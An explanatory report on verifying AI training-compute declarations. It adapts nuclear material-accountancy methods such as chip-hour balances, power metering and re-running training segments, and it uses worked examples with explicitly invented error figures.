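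Scher and Thiergart suggest using the network to prevent large training runs instead of measuring them. Inspectors would allow fast connections within groups of, for example, 128 chips, but only slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry answers to users but not the much larger corrections to a model's parameters.

### Re-running part of the work

An inspector can also repeat some of the training. The operator saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and program used between saves. The inspector picks an interval at random, reruns the training from the copy saved at its start and checks whether the result matches the copy saved at its end.

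If the operator divides the hypothetical run into 1,000 equal intervals, each takes 10²² FLOP. Re-running ten of them takes 1 percent of the original compute, or 250 chips for 37 days. The inspector can count every operation in those ten intervals, with and without recomputation, so this is the only measurement that directly shows which definition the operator used. Scaling the count up to the full run adds a random error if the intervals differ, and sampling more intervals reduces it.

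Two chips can round numbers differently or add them in a different order, so an honest re-run may not match exactly. An inspector who allows for small differences gives a dishonest operator some room to cheat. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) avoids this by requiring every bit to match, but it covers inference, the use of a finished model, and not training. It estimates that checking a random sample would take 0.001 to 0.16 percent of the daily compute for a service with the traffic of OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to many models.

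Ordinary processors could do this checking. The paper's main estimate is about 3 processors, and its most pessimistic estimate is 275. The pessimistic estimate seems to assume that the processors run at full speed. At 60 percent of full speed, which the paper uses for its main estimate, it would be about 460, still a small number for a large service.

However many intervals the inspector samples, re-running tests only the work that the operator has declared. If other chips were training a second model, every sampled interval could still match. An operator might also prepare data and code that pass the check but are not what they seem, and Baker and colleagues list tests for this as another open problem.

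### What could inspectors use now?

A government that wanted to check a declaration in late 2026 could start with chip counts and documents. The other methods are at different stages of development.

| Measurement | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and hours | Ordinary inspection methods | Access to the site, and a trustworthy figure for utilisation |
| Signed counters | Some security features in current chips | Tamper-proof enclosures and counting rules that all sides trust |
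| Electricity | Meters, and laboratory measurements on single chips | An independent reading of clock speed, and tests on whole data centres |
| Network taps | Designs | Suitable devices and a reliable way to analyse the traffic |
| Re-running samples | Exact matching for inference | Secure computers that both sides trust, and tests against deceptive data |

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the verification mechanisms they studied needed years of research. They were still fairly optimistic, because physical access can replace a lot of technology and inspections could begin at once. A data centre could keep a record of its chips' work for outsiders to check, but Scher and Thiergart judged that verifying the absence of large training runs would be difficult overall. They thought engineers could probably design and test one kind of guarantee processor in less than two years and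 then add it to existing chips.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their sealed processor is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about timing. They expect that operators could get around both on-chip and off-chip measurements until researchers make substantial progress, and that the strongest network taps would need redesigned hardware. They see more immediate promise in interviews and whistleblowers, which need no new technology, although loyal or frightened staff may reveal nothing.

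They also disagree about where to put the instruments. Baker and colleagues think that features inside the chip could eventually give the smallest margin of error, but that inspectors might not trust the chip's supplier. External sensors avoid that problem, and in 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote that power meters combined with re-running could work as a verification layer on their own. The 2026 experiment, which Mauricio Baker also co-wrote, supports the combination more than the meter, because power readings alone could not rule out hidden work larger than the declared run.

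## Could paired measurements expose a false compute declaration?

An inspector can estimate a developer's compute from an electricity meter, a log or a re-run of the training, then subtract that estimate from the declared figure, as inspectors do with drums of uranium. No published study appears to have applied D or MUF-D to compute. The closest work, on compute accounting, compares the computing time a data centre has available with the uses its operator declares. The two main examples in this section are therefore illustrations with invented error figures.

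### D for one training run

Suppose a developer uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model but declares 0.96 × 10²⁵, just under a legal threshold of 10²⁵. The developer's records divide the run into 100 equal segments and give 0.96 × 10²³ for each, when each really took 1.2 × 10²³. The inspector picks 25 segments at random and estimates the operations in each from an electricity meter. On average:

D = 100 × (0.96 − 1.2) × 10²³ = −0.24 × 10²⁵ FLOP

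Each estimate has a random error of 10 percent. The conversion from energy to operations adds another 10 percent error, which is the same for every segment because the same chips were running the same program. If the developer's count is exact, the standard deviation of D, as a share of the true total, is √(0.10² / 25 + 0.10²), or 10.2 percent.

With a 5 percent false alarm rate, the smallest falsification the test can detect 95 percent of the time is 3.29 times the standard deviation of the test statistic, or about 34 percent of the run. The developer has hidden only 20 percent, so the chance of detection is below 95 percent.

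| Segments checked | Shared error | Detection floor | Chance of detecting the 20% understatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10% | 34% | 62% |
| 100 | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 25 | 2% | 9% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 2% | 7% | almost 100% |

Checking every segment barely helps, while a better conversion factor makes the understatement easy to detect.

These figures express the error as a share of the true total, which the inspector doesn't know. An inspector who calculated the alarm limit from the declared total would set it closer to zero and detect the understatement about 74 percent of the time.

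Even after an alarm, the inspector may not be able to tell whether the run crossed the threshold. If the inspector's estimate is exactly right, at 1.2 × 10²⁵, the 90 percent confidence interval with a 10 percent shared error runs from 1.0 to 1.4 × 10²⁵. With a 2 percent shared error, it runs from 1.14 to 1.26 × 10²⁵, clearly above the threshold.

A significant D also wouldn't prove that the developer lied. The difference could be estimation error, since the European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent, and 0.96 × 10²⁵ plus 30 percent is 1.25 × 10²⁵. Recomputation could also explain it, because repeating the whole forward pass once would make an honest 0.96 × 10²⁵ look like 1.28 × 10²⁵.

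The developer could also reach the same false total by declaring 80 of the 100 segments correctly and leaving out the other 20. Every segment the inspector picked would then match, and D would be zero. To notice the missing segments, the inspector has to ask what the chips were doing during the time the declared segments don't cover.

### A balance of chip-hours

Compute accounting answers that question with a balance. A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour, and the number of chip-hours at a site is simply the number of chips multiplied by the time. In the notation of nuclear accountancy:

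MUF = available chip-hours − declared inference − declared training − declared idle time

Baker and colleagues say the aim is to show that declared uses account for a high fraction of the computing that took place. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, the data centre operator keeps a register of what the chips did, lets inspectors verify it, and then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

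Suppose a site has 100 units of chip-hours. The operator secretly uses 15 of them to train a model and hides this by overstating how much it used for inference.

| | Operator's figure | Inspector's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 100 | 100 |
| Inference | 60 | 45 |
| Declared training | 30 | 30 |
| Idle | 10 | 10 |
| Unaccounted for | 0 | 15 |

The operator's books balance, so MUF is zero. The balance subtracts uses, as it does shipments, so D is −(60 − 45), or −15. MUF-D is then 0 − (−15) = 15, the size of the hidden run. As with plutonium, MUF-D would also be 15 if the operator had left the gap in the books.

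If this site had the 25,000 A100 chips of the hypothetical run described earlier and the period lasted 37 days, 15 percent of its chip-hours would yield about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, the operator would need about eight months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector should therefore add up MUF-D over successive periods, as they would to detect a slow theft of plutonium.

The inspector can count the chips exactly, but has to estimate how long they were used for each purpose. If the error in measuring inference is 10 percent of the declared 60 units, or 6 units, the floor is about 20 units and the chance of detecting the hidden 15 units is about 80 percent. An error of 2 percent lowers the floor to about 4 units.

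Measuring training with the same meter as inference can make the balance worse. At the low-enriched uranium plant, a single scale's errors mostly cancelled because receipts and product have opposite signs in the balance. Inference and training have the same sign, so a 10 percent meter error on both adds up to 9 units out of 90. That raises the floor to about 30 units.

### How many chip-hours should the declared work take?

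Baker and colleagues write that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation, even with outside sensors. Utilisation can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent. They propose three ways to draw up the balance anyway.

One option is to assume that the operator worked efficiently. The inspector divides the declared operations by the chips' peak speed times the highest plausible utilisation, and counts any further chip-hours as unexplained. The earlier invented run took 22.2 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilisation. An inspector who thought 50 percent was achievable would accept only 17.8 million and treat a fifth of an honest operator's time as suspicious. But if the inspector assumed 40 percent and the operator secretly reached 50, the operator would finish the declared work early and could use the remaining fifth of the time for a hidden run. Baker and colleagues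 suggest giving honest operators technical help to reach the assumed efficiency.

Alternatively, the inspector can use power readings to estimate the total number of operations the chips execute, and limit the ratio of that total to the declared number. A strict limit leaves little room for hidden work, but it would forbid recomputation and so make training more expensive.

The remaining option is to accept only chip-hours whose power draw or network traffic matches the pattern expected from the declared work. An operator might evade this check by compressing the work into less time while preserving its pattern, and Baker and colleagues recommend testing whether that is possible.

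Kimpson and colleagues calculated bounds on how much work an operator could hide from power readings. The bounds assume a perfect meter and the worst possible operator and do not give a probability, so they are not detection floors, but they come entirely from errors that more readings cannot remove. For an inspector who has re-run the declared work, and whose chips are assumed to differ from the operator's by 0.05 picojoules per operation, the bound is 34 percent of full capacity, which matches the floor in the first example only by coincidence. For chips from different makers, with an assumed difference of 0.2 picojoules, the bound rises to about 54 percent. Under their most restrictive assumptions it is 5.9 percent, and a trusted reading of the chip's idle power would roughly halve that.

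### Invented work

The operator in the second example had to invent 15 units of inference to close the books. The inspector can look for invented work directly, by re-running a random sample of what the operator declared. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training runs, gives the chance that a forgery escapes:

chance of passing ≤ (1 − s)ᵏ

Here s is the fraction of segments that the developer never computed, and k is the number the inspector re-runs. If 10 percent of the segments are fabricated, re-running 29 gives the inspector a 95 percent chance of catching the forgery. The same reasoning applies when an inspector looks for empty cans in a store. In the second example, a quarter of the declared inference is invented, so re-running 11 records would be enough if all the records were the same size.

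The forger in *SciCheck* saved the same copy of the model as both the start and the end of each fabricated segment. Re-running such a segment changes the model, so the result obviously doesn't match the saved end. Of the 22 forged runs that passed, 21 did so because all ten segments in the sample happened to be genuine.

A more careful operator could invent work that passes a re-run. Baker and colleagues describe operators who submit the same work several times, declare inference whose answers they can predict with little compute, or add useless calculations to the declared code without ever running them. Inspectors can look for duplicates and ask for a calculation's intermediate results as well as its answer. Baker and colleagues consider the useless calculations the hardest to counter, since the inspector's re-run would include them and still produce the right output. The inspector would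 then accept that the declared work used chip-hours that in fact went to something else.

### Where computation differs from nuclear material

An inspector can weigh a drum of powder a month after the operator does, but cannot measure a computation after it has run, because the chip looks the same whether it was training a model overnight or idle. The balance of chip-hours therefore has no inventories, and if the inspector's meter fails for a week, that week's computation cannot be measured later.

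While the chips are running, the inspector has to preserve something to check afterward. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper, Cankaya proposes network taps that record a digital fingerprint of all traffic, while the operator keeps the data itself. The inspector later asks for random samples, which have to match the fingerprints, so the operator cannot rewrite the records after learning which ones the inspector wants. The "mailbox" at an enrichment plant works on the same principle. Petrie and colleagues instead propose sealed processors that would keep the record next to the chip.

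Compute inspectors also measure in a different unit from the one the law uses. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares AI training to uranium enrichment, but calls the analogy inexact because chips carry out the process and are not the material being processed. A nuclear inspector balances kilograms to find missing kilograms, whereas a compute inspector can balance chip-hours but must convert them to operations to apply the legal threshold. Most of the error comes from that conversion.

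Nobody has a long record of paired compute measurements from which to estimate that error, while the IAEA has more than 30 years of paired measurements of nuclear material. If the 10 percent shared error in the first example were an estimate from five data centres, a 90 percent confidence interval for the true error would run from about 6.5 to 24 percent, so the floor could be anywhere from about 22 to 78 percent of the run. New generations of chips would also make old paired measurements less useful, whereas a platform scale changes little from one decade to the next.

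The operator may also be able to distort the reference data, just as false declarations can widen the tolerance at a nuclear plant. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a monitor that compares a chip's current with earlier recordings of permitted work on the same chip. When training made up about 5 percent of the recordings that set the alarm limit, the monitor missed one form of hidden training completely and raised no extra alarms on permitted work. Kimpson compares the recordings to the reference warhead, or template, used in warhead verification, where the hard part is showing that the template is genuine.

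The balance does not cover a data centre that the inspector doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden sites as a separate task. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a known cluster, but does not address that search. A hidden site need not be large, since about 2,500 A100s at 40 percent utilisation would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a year.

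Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings, because few companies make advanced chips. Finding large buildings may also not be enough, since operators can link several small sites to train one model. Tracking chips gives another balance, in which the number of chips made should equal the number at known sites plus the number that owners have scrapped.

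### Where compute is easier to verify

An inspector can count chips exactly, unlike powder or solution, because they are whole items, like finished fuel assemblies. The balance of chips should therefore come to zero every time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens chip registries to the IAEA's material accountancy partly for this reason. It also points out that chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at a border cannot detect them.

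Re-running a computation can also be far more accurate than any chemical analysis. Baker and colleagues list six reasons why two runs of the same inference might give different answers, such as random choices in the program or a different order of additions, and they suggest a fairly simple remedy for each. The studies they cite found at most about 30 memory errors per billion hours of device operation. Because hardware faults are this rare, the inspector can repeat any calculation that gives a large mismatch. According to Cankaya, the only relevant setting that changes during inference is how many requests the chip handles at once, which the operator can log as a single number.

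If re-running training became equally exact, the inspector in the first example would need only one segment. The inspector would count 1.2 × 10²³ operations against a declared 0.96 × 10²³, and conversion error could not explain the difference. The inspector would still need the balance of chip-hours to look for segments that the developer left out.

### Do specialists think nuclear verification is a good model?

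Baker's study, the main one on nuclear verification as a precedent for AI, is fairly optimistic. It concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on large-scale training would be no worse than those that governments managed in nuclear arms control. The preparation needed is substantial, because researchers have to develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and governments have to set up a limited inspection system early so that they can expand it when needed.

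Part of Baker's case is that the strongest widely used verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because there were at most a few known attempts at serious violations to detect, and weaker systems had failed before governments improved them.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, presents Baker as a counterpoint to researchers who doubt that AI verification could become as robust as nuclear verification. They point out that AI is software, changes quickly and is hard to see into. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is more optimistic. It proposes data centre audits and tamper-resistant reporting from chips, modelled on the IAEA's mix of inspections, surveillance and material accountancy.

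*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* acknowledges the parallels but adds limits that better measurement would not remove. The IAEA works with the consent of states and cannot enforce its findings alone, and its system took decades to build. A finished model can also be copied, and if it leaks, the people who receive it do not need the training compute that inspectors were trying to account for.

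*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) questions whether compute is the right thing to measure. It argues that the IAEA's authority rests on physical measurements and that AI capabilities have no equivalent. This objection is stronger against an inspectorate for capabilities than against one for compute, since chips and electricity are physical.

Cankaya expects that verifying only totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference, would not be enough against covert development or use. This is right for a treaty that bans certain uses of AI, because an operator could declare 60 units of inference, run exactly 60 and use all of them for a banned purpose. Both D and MUF-D would then be zero.
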